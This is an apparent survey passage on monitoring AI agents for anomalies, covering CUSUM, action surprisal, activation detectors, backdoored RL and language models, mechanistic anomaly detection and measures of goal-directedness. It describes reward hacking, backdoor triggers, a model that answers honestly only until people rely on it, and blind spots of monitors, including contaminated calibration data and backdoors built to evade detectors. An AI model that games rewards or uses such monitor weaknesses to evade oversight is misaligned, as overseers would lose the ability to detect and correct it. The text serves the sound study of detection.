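Window methods rely on a normal policy producing similar statistics from one window to the next. They can detect a change in the delivery robot's preferences if the designers include the share of right turns among the statistics, since that share would jump from about 0.1 to 0.6 over the last ten trips. A monitor that tracked only speed and battery charge would miss the change.

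The statistics can be very simple. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only the average over a run and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. They report accuracy about 5 percentage points above strong competitors, with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation. They conclude that many kinds of anomaly leave traces in a few basic statistics. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that the standard tests contain few subtle anomalies.

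Slow changes call for a running total. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, adds up how far a measurement eₜ exceeds its normal average ν:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

The slack k makes the total drift down during normal operation, and the floor at zero stops a long normal period from pushing the total so low that it hides a later fault. Suppose a robot's trips take 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, until a worn bearing adds 2 seconds to each trip. With k = 1 and an alarm at 10, and if trip times follow a bell curve, CUSUM detects the change after about 10 trips on average and raises a false alarm about once in 900 normal trips. A threshold on single trips with the same false alarm rate would take about 50 trips to detect the change.

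CUSUM can use any anomaly score as its measurement. Nasvytis and colleagues added it to DEXTER and set the threshold to give false alarms in 1% of normal runs. In the noise test, DEXTER with CUSUM took an average of 20 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 200 for the dynamics-model detector with CUSUM. CUSUM assumes that the measurement has a stable average under the normal policy. It suits lasting shifts in that average, but can miss brief anomalies and lasting ones that don't change the average.

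### Actions that a reference policy would rarely take

The most direct check on the agent itself is the negative log-probability of its action under a reference policy:

score = −ln π_ref(a|s)

The turn counter works this way. It gave ten trips with six to depot B a score of 14.24 nats, compared with the usual 3.25 nats. The reference can be a model fitted to the calibration data or a frozen copy of the agent's network. A frozen copy that receives the same observations as the agent is nearly useless for detecting sensor faults, because both respond to the faulty readings in the same way. The score rises when someone replaces or retrains the agent's network, or when something overrides the agent's choices.

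For the same reason, comparing an agent with a frozen copy of itself doesn't reveal goal misgeneralization. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, it took actions that its own network assigned high probability, and a frozen copy would have assigned them the same probability.

A monitor that looks only for high scores will also miss behavior that is too regular. If a robot's steering has jammed to the left and it takes every parcel to depot A, it scores 0.105 nats a trip, while a normal robot averages 0.325. The designers can fix this by adding a lower limit.

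A single unlikely action doesn't prove that an agent has a new policy. According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), an observer can't reject a hypothesis about an agent outright while every action the agent takes has some probability under that hypothesis, so the observer needs a statistical test. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes several earlier methods that compared predicted probabilities with the frequency of each action over a recent window. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) instead draws artificial action sequences from the assumed policy and computes how often they would differ from the prediction at least as much as the real sequence does. The observer rejects the assumed policy if they almost never would.

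None of these formulas contains a reward or a target. Consider two delivery robots, one that prefers depot A but makes a mistake on one trip in ten, and one that has no preference and turns left with probability 0.9 because of a quirk of its training. If they otherwise behave identically, every score above has the same distribution for both. The monitors work equally well for either robot because they assume only that normal behavior will continue and that the calibration data cover it. (Designers can apply many of the same formulas to a network's activations.)

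### Nine faults in a moon lander

Most tests of these monitors keep the policy fixed and change the agent's sensors or environment. Danesh and Fern established this approach in 2021, using four sensor faults and four changes in dynamics, such as wind or altered gravity, in seven simulated tasks. They avoided faults that would make the agent crash immediately, since a crash is trivial to detect. AUROC, averaged over four prediction methods, was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. The detectors also raised false alarms on about one normal step in ten, which Danesh and Fern considered far too many for practical use.

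The 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues compares eight detectors on nine faults. It uses one policy, a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each action and reliably lands the simulated craft. Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector on 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs per fault, with each fault starting at step 166 of 500. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and its average delay. An average delay of 334 steps means that the detector never raised an alarm.

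| Fault | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading gains a random error | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings trade places in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
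| Observation delay | Readings arrive several steps late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | The craft keeps repeating one engine action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change in state is too large | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | The same excess builds up over 200 steps | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | The excess occurs only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334.0 |

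Averaged over the nine faults, the dynamics model had the highest AUROC (0.874), followed by window statistics (0.839), kernel density (0.730), ensemble disagreement (0.720), the autoencoder (0.705) and Mahalanobis distance (0.649). CUSUM (0.495) and a Lyapunov detector (0.539), which measures how quickly a trajectory separates from the most similar stretch of normal data, were close to chance. CUSUM did not have the highest AUROC even on gradual drift, the fault that should suit it best.

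Comparing a detector's scores before and after a fault begins can overstate how well the detector works. A landing has phases, and scores can rise late in a run even when nothing is wrong. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.901 by this method, but it still got 0.812 when Mittag and colleagues marked the later part of fault-free runs as anomalous. They therefore compared each score after a fault began with the score at the same step of a normal run that started identically. With this control, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, and the dynamics model's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

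The dynamics model's very high threshold delayed its alarms by 271.9 steps on average. It raised no alarms in the 20 runs with action-conditioned dynamics. For scaled dynamics, window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC than the dynamics model (0.899 against 0.927) but raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. Lowering the threshold would cause more false alarms. To catch 95% of the anomalous steps, the dynamics model would have to flag 38% of the normal ones, averaged over the nine faults. An operator would soon ignore a monitor with that many false alarms unless it combined evidence from many steps.

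A detector can also raise an alarm quickly by chance. CUSUM had the shortest delay for action-conditioned dynamics, at 146 steps, but its AUROC there was 0.470. Its scores were no higher than in normal runs, so its alarms probably had little to do with the fault.

The AUROC for action-conditioned dynamics is low (0.636) partly because the benchmark labels every step after the fault's onset as anomalous, although the fault changes only the steps when the main engine fires. If the engine fired on 27% of the steps after onset and the rest looked normal, even a perfect detector of the altered steps would score about 0.636. Scoring whole runs might make this fault look much easier to detect.

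Detection also depends on the size of the fault. The dynamics model's AUROC of 0.927 for scaled dynamics comes from a simulation in which every change in state was 2.2 times its normal size. At 1.15 times the normal size, its AUROC was 0.608.

The four highest scores in the table also come from somewhat artificial faults. Mittag and colleagues edited the readings in recordings of normal runs, so the policy never reacted to the altered readings, whereas a lander that received false readings in flight would also fly differently. They added the observation delay to recordings too, but applied the other four faults while the lander was flying. They tested only one policy in one simulator, so the ranking of detectors may not carry over to other agents.

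The more serious limitation for monitoring an agent's goals is that all nine faults affect sensors, actuators or dynamics. If someone replaced the lander's network with one trained to hover, the physics would be the same, so an accurate dynamics model would be unlikely to raise an alarm. Kernel density might well flag a craft that stays in the air, but the benchmark doesn't test either method on such a change.

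### Tests that change the policy

A few experiments do change the agent's policy. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which two predators have to catch two prey on a 10 × 10 grid. One predator switches at regular intervals between a policy that chases prey X and one that chases prey Y. The other predator has to work out which policy is active from its partner's actions.

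The monitor keeps a running error for each policy. An action with probability π(a|s) adds 1 − π(a|s), and the monitor then subtracts a decay:

decay = α · Σ π(a|s)·(1 − π(a|s)) + (1 − α) · (n − 1)/n

The sum is the average error of an agent that follows the policy. The fraction (n − 1)/n is the average error of an agent that picks among the n actions at random, which stands in for any other policy. The strictness α sets the balance between these two averages. The running error cannot fall below zero. When it reaches a threshold for the currently assumed policy, the monitor reports a policy switch.

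Each trip to A adds 0.1 to the delivery robot's running error, and each trip to B adds 0.9. A normal robot adds 0.18 per trip on average. With α = 0.9, the decay is 0.212 per trip, so the error tends to fall by 0.032. If the robot starts sending six parcels in ten to B, the error rises by 0.368 per trip on average. With α = 0.99, a normal robot's error falls by only 0.003 per trip, so the error added by a short chance run of trips to B takes much longer to disappear. Mridul and colleagues found that stricter settings identified the active policy more accurately, but they warn of more false positives.

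In the tests, the running error stayed low for the correct policy and rose rapidly after a switch. The partner's average reward per game was 90.0, compared with 60.1 for a partner trained without such a monitor. The tests show that a behavior-level monitor can detect a change of goal using only action probabilities, without representing any goal. But this monitor had exact copies of both policies, and chasing a different animal often requires a different move. Detection would be harder with only calibration data and a subtler change.

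In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from the intended ones. In one traffic simulation, the intended reward favored short travel times, but the agents earned reward for a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This kept traffic on the highway fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

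Their test gives a detector one trusted policy, which performs acceptably, and asks it to sort other policies into acceptable and problematic. The detector runs an unknown policy and compares its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would have in the same states. One measure is the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

It is 0 when the two policies have the same probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same action. For a delivery robot whose probability of choosing depot A has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, it is 0.155.

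Averaging the Hellinger distance over a run gave AUROCs of 0.81, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.89 on four traffic tasks and 0.60 on a task about pandemic restrictions. Using the range of the distances within a run instead raised the pandemic score to 0.88 but lowered one traffic score from 0.75 to 0.57. A third detector, based on another distance between probability distributions, did worse than guessing on the pandemic task (0.45). Each detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task, and an operator would not know in advance which one to use.

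These figures are also imprecise because each of the five tasks has only 10 to 23 policies. The first traffic task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which gives 21 pairs to rank, so ranking one pair differently changes the AUROC by almost 5 percentage points. The detectors also need the unknown policy's action probabilities, whereas many runtime monitors have access only to the actions it takes.

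More policies would make the figures more precise, but distance from a trusted policy would still measure how differently a policy behaves, not how harmful it is. On the traffic task where averaging scored 0.55, the trusted policy was a network with only four hidden units, and a better policy would probably also behave differently from it. The delivery robot's distance of 0.155 would be the same if its operators had asked for more deliveries to depot B.

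*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the same objection to a common check in language model training. Developers track the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from a reference policy, which is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the new policy's actions. The divergence does not show what has changed, and a model can adopt a flattering tone while barely changing it.

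## Monitors that flag unusual internal activations

Two networks can give an action the same probability but compute it differently. A monitor that reads the activations can sometimes detect the difference, which scores based only on states, transitions or actions would miss.

Suppose the delivery robot's network computes two values at the junction, one responding to the label on the parcel and the other to stickers on the wall. The network adds them and turns left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)). On normal trips, the label value averages 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the sticker value averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the robot turns left with a probability of about 0.9. Then the robot carries an unlabeled parcel past a new sticker, which makes the label value 0 and the sticker value 2.2. The probability of a left turn is still 0.9, and its surprisal is still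 0.105 nats. But the label value is now 11 standard deviations from its average, and the sticker value is 22. If the two values normally vary independently, the Mahalanobis score is 11² + 22² = 605, compared with an average of 2 on normal trips.

This score assumes only that normal operation will keep producing activations like those in the calibration data. Like the other behavior-level scores, it doesn't require any claim about the agent's goals.

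### Fitting a detector to a network

Engineers run the network on inputs they trust and record the activations at one or more layers. They can fit a Mahalanobis score to these records just as they would to recorded states. They can also use the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted records around a new point with the density around its neighbors. This works better when the normal data form several clusters.

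Another option is to train an autoencoder on the trusted activations and use its reconstruction error to measure how unusual a new activation is. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes a related method for language models. A clean model is trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, and the remaining differences are concentrated where the suspect model has a hidden behavior.

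A detector can also measure how much each component affects the output. Attribution patching estimates how much the output would change if a component's activation were replaced with another value, such as its average. On the robot's sticker trip, setting the sticker value to its average of 0 would lower the probability of a left turn from 0.9 to 0.5, but on a normal trip it would change almost nothing. The detector collects these effects for all components and scores them as it would a list of activations.

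### Backdoored policies

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a network. The agent acts normally until a particular trigger appears. Backdoors are convenient for testing monitors because researchers know when the abnormal behavior should occur.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) considers a user who has the trained network and the original environment but knows nothing about the trigger. An earlier defense removed unfamiliar components from the agent's observations. In the video game Breakout, it worked when the trigger was a white square in the corner but failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall of bricks, which looks like an ordinary part of the game.

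Vyas and colleagues tested their own detector in a grid world where an agent must find a gap in a river of lava. Three extra lava squares appear at varying positions. When they line up with the river to form a cross, this triggers the backdoored agent to walk into the lava. Without the trigger, this agent and a benign one both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

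Vyas and colleagues used a simple detector. They recorded neuron activations in 10,000 episodes without triggers and set a lower and an upper limit for each neuron at chosen percentiles of its activations. The detector counts the activations outside these limits and raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, it detected 92% of the episodes with triggers and raised false alarms in 3% of the others, for an F1 of 0.94. The highest AUROC was 0.98.

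These results are probably optimistic. Vyas and colleagues compared nine pairs of percentiles and 80 thresholds, and identifying the best combination requires episodes with triggers, which the user would not have. Triggers were also common in the test. If one episode in a thousand contained a trigger, the F1 would be about 0.06. They also report no test of the detector on the benign agent facing the same cross of lava, so the rare layout, rather than the backdoor, might have caused some of the alarms.

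Later work has moved toward the network's outputs. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the probability pₖ of each action with its average μₖ and standard deviation σₖ in clean runs:

score = ½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

They argue that a backdoor distorts these probabilities even when the trigger is absent. In Breakout, the scores of backdoored policies were more spread out than those of clean ones, while in a simulated sumo match they were abnormally concentrated. If the score stays high for several steps, their system can replace the agent's action with one typical for that moment, whereas the detector of Vyas and colleagues only raises an alarm. The choice of clean runs is critical because, if the only available runs come from the backdoored policy, any distortion present without the trigger becomes part of the baseline.

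*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) also aims to detect attacks at individual steps. It uses the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data it was fitted to. Over seven games, it had an average AUROC of 0.856 for attacks that alter the agent's observations and 0.859 for attacks by an opposing agent. These averages are lower than the best result in the lava world, but they cover many more situations.

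*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for a backdoor's trigger before an attack happens, by looking for sequences of an opponent's actions that give the agent low rewards. This search wouldn't reveal a backdoor that leaves the rewards looking normal. Yu and colleagues raise that possibility as a weakness of several earlier defenses.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed a more general version of the problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. His example is a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In all the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later the model predicts the same image for a plan in which a robber swaps the diamond for a fake. The prediction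 looks ordinary, but the usual explanation for it, that the diamond is in the vault, no longer applies.

Formally, f(x) is a property of the model's output on input x, and E[f] is its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted data. The detector should flag even an ordinary input if the model processes it in an unusual way.

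Christiano hopes that monitoring internal activations would also detect a model that gives honest answers in training only because it has to, then gives false ones once people rely on it. The model has the same goal in both periods, so a monitor that correctly inferred the goal would find no change, even though different mechanisms would determine the answers.

The main obstacle was that nobody had an adequate definition of "explanation" for a large network. Christiano suggested backdoors as a practical test. He expects it to be much easier to recognize a trigger when it appears than to find a backdoor by inspecting an idle model, and a runtime monitor only has to recognize the trigger.

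### Language models with two ways of answering

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. In an addition task, for instance, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. Their detector used probes, small models that predict the answer from the activations at each layer. They fitted a Mahalanobis score to the probes' outputs on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether it could separate hard questions that mentioned Bob from hard questions that mentioned Alice.

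EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could get a perfect score just by recognizing the two names. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each way of answering. They fitted the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, using four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on the hardest quarter, using twelve new names of each type.

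A Mahalanobis score on the activations now had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B. The results varied widely between tasks. The table gives the detectors' average and best AUROC on three tasks for which both models had learned the two ways of answering.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
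| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Testing a detector only on arithmetic would give a very misleading impression of how well it works elsewhere. Performance also depends on the layer. On Llama's multiplication questions, a detector based on attribution patching had an average AUROC of 0.650 across layers but 0.888 at layer 31. Finding the best layer requires known anomalies, which operators usually lack.

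One comparison tests whether activations can reveal an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary output. The Mahalanobis detector for Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Bob's faulty rule gives the same answer as Alice's correct reasoning, slightly higher than the 0.790 on questions where the answers differ. So the detector doesn't depend on a wrong answer, but it may be detecting a difference in how the model represents the two groups of names rather than the faulty rule.

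Adding more detectors of the same type would help little. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis score and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and in EleutherAI's earlier tests it did notably better on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. But simply combining it with activations didn't improve the average, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no mechanistic method consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

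Detectors that could analyze all the test questions together did better, with an average AUROC of up to 0.936 for Mistral. These detectors are useful for reviewing logs, but a runtime monitor has to score each input as it arrives.

### Testing which inputs depend on the same mechanism

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to the network's weights instead of examining its activations. For both trusted inputs and the new one, they record how each change affects the probability of the network's original answer. If the network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, their answers should become more or less probable together. The new input's score is its average correlation with the trusted inputs, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

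In one test, they trained the language model Gemma 2-2B to reply with a hostile phrase whenever a user's biography indicated a software engineer. The model had to infer the profession from the text, so no fixed word served as the trigger. The Mahalanobis score and an autoencoder performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.554 and 0.454, while the new method reached 0.982. With a fixed marker as the trigger and enough training, all three exceeded 0.94. The activation-based detectors thus failed on the subtle trigger, which is the more worrying case. Keenan and colleagues also warn that an attacker can make a backdoor harder for activation-based detectors to find.

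Their method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly, but under easier conditions than those of Johnston and colleagues. The test used only arithmetic, kept the original two names, had no jump in difficulty, and scored all the inputs together.

The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold first, then running this method only on the inputs it flags. Even then, the slower check would often finish too late to stop an action by a robot that acts several times a second.

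### Harmless novelty and familiar faults

An unusual mechanism may be benign. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a clever defense that stops a real robber is also a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. Christiano warns that a detector might flag this defense just as it would flag a tampered camera. He suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defense works, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, whereas a robber who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately, so the normal readings no longer share a cause. It is an open question whether a detector could make this distinction in a large network.

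The experiments with Alice and Bob also understate the problem of false alarms. EleutherAI found that, on some tasks, hard questions produced quite different activations from easy ones. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. If both sets get higher anomaly scores than the easy questions, a threshold set on easy questions could raise an alarm for nearly every hard one, even with a high AUROC.

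The opposite error occurs when a bad mechanism is already active in the calibration data. Keenan and colleagues tested this with a backdoored image classifier by adding images with the backdoor's trigger to the calibration data. When these images made up 5% of the data, the monitor's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of a variant that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

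Christiano's proposal allows for some contamination of the trusted data. The designers choose a share ε larger than the probability of any bad mechanisms in that data. The detector flags a new output if it depends on mechanisms that together account for no more than ε of the trusted behavior. Suppose the label explains 99% of the robot's normal left turns and the sticker explains 1%. With ε = 2%, the detector flags a turn caused by the sticker, but with ε = 0.5%, it accepts the turn as normal. A higher ε catches more contamination but also flags more harmless mechanisms that are rare.

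No reasonable ε helps if the bad mechanism is active throughout the calibration data. In CoinRun, for example, whatever drove the agent to the end of the level was active in every training run.

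## When a policy counts as goal-directed

A goal-inference monitor makes sense only if the agent's behavior follows from a goal. Finding a reward function that fits the behavior doesn't establish this, because one can be found for any policy.

### Every policy maximizes some reward

If the delivery robot always alternates between depots A and B, a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the robot does next and 0 for anything else makes this behavior optimal. A reward function of this kind exists for any deterministic policy. For a policy that chooses at random, the reward for each action can be set to ln π(a|s), the logarithm of the policy's own probability for it. The maximum-entropy model then reproduces the policy exactly, so the reward function adds nothing to the description of the policy.

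*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, used this fact to challenge the inference that any sufficiently capable AI will pursue goals. The inference matters because a capable agent with the wrong goal would be dangerous. It starts from the fact that inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Someone who prefers the train to the bus, the bus to a bicycle and the bicycle to the train would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money. An agent that never accepts such losses behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* states the resulting advice, which is to assign consistent numerical values to whatever you care about and maximize their expected sum.

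Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's objection as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behavior whatsoever maximizes some utility function.
2. Some behavior is not goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system's behavior maximizes some utility function does not imply that the behavior is goal-directed.

The reward function for the alternating robot illustrates premise 1. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories. An agent could have a utility function that ranks its actual history above all others, whatever it has done.

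To support premise 2, Shah describes a robot that just twitches. It isn't trying to twitch for as long as possible, yet it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitching and 0 to everything else. One reader of Fernandez's comment rejects the premise because an engineer may have built the robot to twitch, in which case it achieves its purpose, as a bottle cap does by keeping liquid in. But if bottle caps count as goal-directed, the term excludes nothing and is useless for choosing a monitor.

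Shah's argument therefore succeeds, though it doesn't show that trained agents lack goals. Reinforcement learning mostly grades policies by their outcomes, so it may well favor policies that steer toward outcomes. Designers would have to check whether training had this effect on their own agent.

Fernandez accepts the argument but thinks it misses a connection between goal-directedness and prediction. He considers a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an optimizer. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modeled the world and searched for the action with the best consequences would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, most people best predict a chess program's next move by asking what they would do to win.

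Shah replies that this proves too much as an argument about danger. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it pursues a goal, but they don't need to worry that it will take over the world. The objection matters less for monitoring, where the question is whether assigning the agent a goal helps predict its behavior.

Shah's preceding essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, gives the more practical criterion that a goal should predict what an agent does in new circumstances. For example, two programs might play tic-tac-toe identically, one by computing the best move from the rules and the other by looking up each move in a table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second plays terribly. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but he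 says he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory.

Saying that a policy has a goal is informative only if we restrict which goals count. Designers could accept only goals about outcomes, only simple goals, or only goals that still predict the policy's behavior when its situation changes. The main measures of goal-directedness differ largely in which of these restrictions they impose.

### Agent or device

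Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compute the probability that a system is an agent. They call a system a device if it is best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is best described by a function it optimizes. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can predict a system either from its physics or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, since "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a huge list of weights, but it can be described briefly as "it wants to win".

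The calculation averages over many possible devices d and many possible utility functions u, each with a prior weight w:

M_d = Σ w_d · P(actions | observations, d)

M_g = Σ w_u · P(actions | observations, u)

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | trajectory) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

An agent in this model takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average the likelihood of the agent's actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the agent has two possible actions and chose the better one k times out of T, this average is 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, k)), where C(T, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from T.

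Suppose a delivery robot made nine of ten trips to A. The goal "reach A" gives these trips a probability of 1/(11 × 10) = 1/110. The goal "reach B" gives the same probability if we treat the robot as an agent that nearly always makes mistakes, and so does a device with an unknown probability of turning left. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore exactly 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 after a thousand trips.

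The result changes once the robot faces varied situations. Suppose the robot reaches ten different junctions once each and always takes the turn toward A. A device has a separate unknown probability for each junction, so its likelihood is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The goal "reach A" has a likelihood of 1/11. "Reach B" again has the same likelihood, because with two depots, always avoiding B amounts to seeking A. The probability that the robot is an agent rises to 98.9%, because one goal explains ten turns that would otherwise need ten separate probabilities.

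Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid world with four colored balloons as the possible goals. A device's move could depend only on the square in front of it and its last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules, including one that follows walls. They classified some trajectories as those of agents and others as those of devices.

The result depends on the observer's priors, as Orseau and colleagues intend. If every computer program counts as a possible device, with shorter programs more probable, some devices will contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the length of the planner, which limits how strongly any trajectory can favor an agent. A prior that also penalizes slow programs weakens this limit, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent model's planning time is not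 penalized. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest a handicap for agents.

### How much better than chance a goal predicts

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates which goal best fits an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces a measure of how well a goal fits, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

They start from a utility function. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. In a Markov decision process, these are the policies π_β of the maximum-entropy model, where β measures how strongly the policy favors utility. At β = 0 it acts at random, a large positive β makes it nearly optimal, and a negative β makes it avoid utility. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best π_β, minus that of a random guess among the n available actions:

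MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers all decisions in a run, and E_π is the average over runs of the actual policy. Gradient ascent can find the best β, much as it finds the weights in maximum-entropy IRL.

In a worked example, a mouse moves toward a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The best π_β also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, so the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is ln(1/2) = −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats.

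For a delivery robot that chooses A with probability 0.9 and the goal "reach A", the calculation is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln(1/2) = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.37 nats per decision

A robot that always chose A would score ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. A robot that chose A with probability 0.1 would also score 0.37, because MEG treats consistently avoiding A as being as goal-directed as consistently choosing it.

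Strict alternation between the depots scores 0 if utility depends only on the depot reached. Every π_β then has a fixed probability p of choosing A on each trip. Half the trips go to A, so the average log probability is ½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, which predicts the trips no better than a coin toss.

But anyone who knew the robot's last destination could predict the next one perfectly. If the utility function may also depend on the previous depot, "go to the depot you didn't visit last" becomes a possible goal, and the score rises from 0 to the maximum of 0.69. The score therefore depends on both the policy and the choice of target variables, which are the quantities a goal may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the goal may refer to the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which brings back the triviality problem. They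 avoid this by letting researchers exclude actions from the target variables.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score a policy gets for any utility function in a given class. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change the score, a uniformly random policy scores 0 for every goal, and no policy can score above 0 for something it cannot influence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a 4 × 10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal square next to a cliff. The score fell toward 0 as they raised the share of random moves. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. This lowered an optimal policy's score for the true reward, because more policies do well when a task is easy. But the policy's highest score over many utility functions stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this behavior better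 than the true reward did. So an inferred goal can be narrower than the reward that produced the policy.

MEG also has practical limitations. Computing it requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the agent aren't enough, and the computation may be infeasible in large environments. A score applies only to the situations in which the policy was run, so the intended goal and the goal the agent learned would both score well on CoinRun's training levels.

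### Would the policy adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects.

"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while going left finds it with probability 0.30. An experimenter then reverses the odds for the cheese and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the mouse switches to going left, its policy depended on the consequences of its actions.

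A rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, since it considers only the system's actual behavior. They also object that when behavior is very simple, a goal can't describe it more compactly. The delivery robot's constant probability of 0.5 at a single junction supports this objection.

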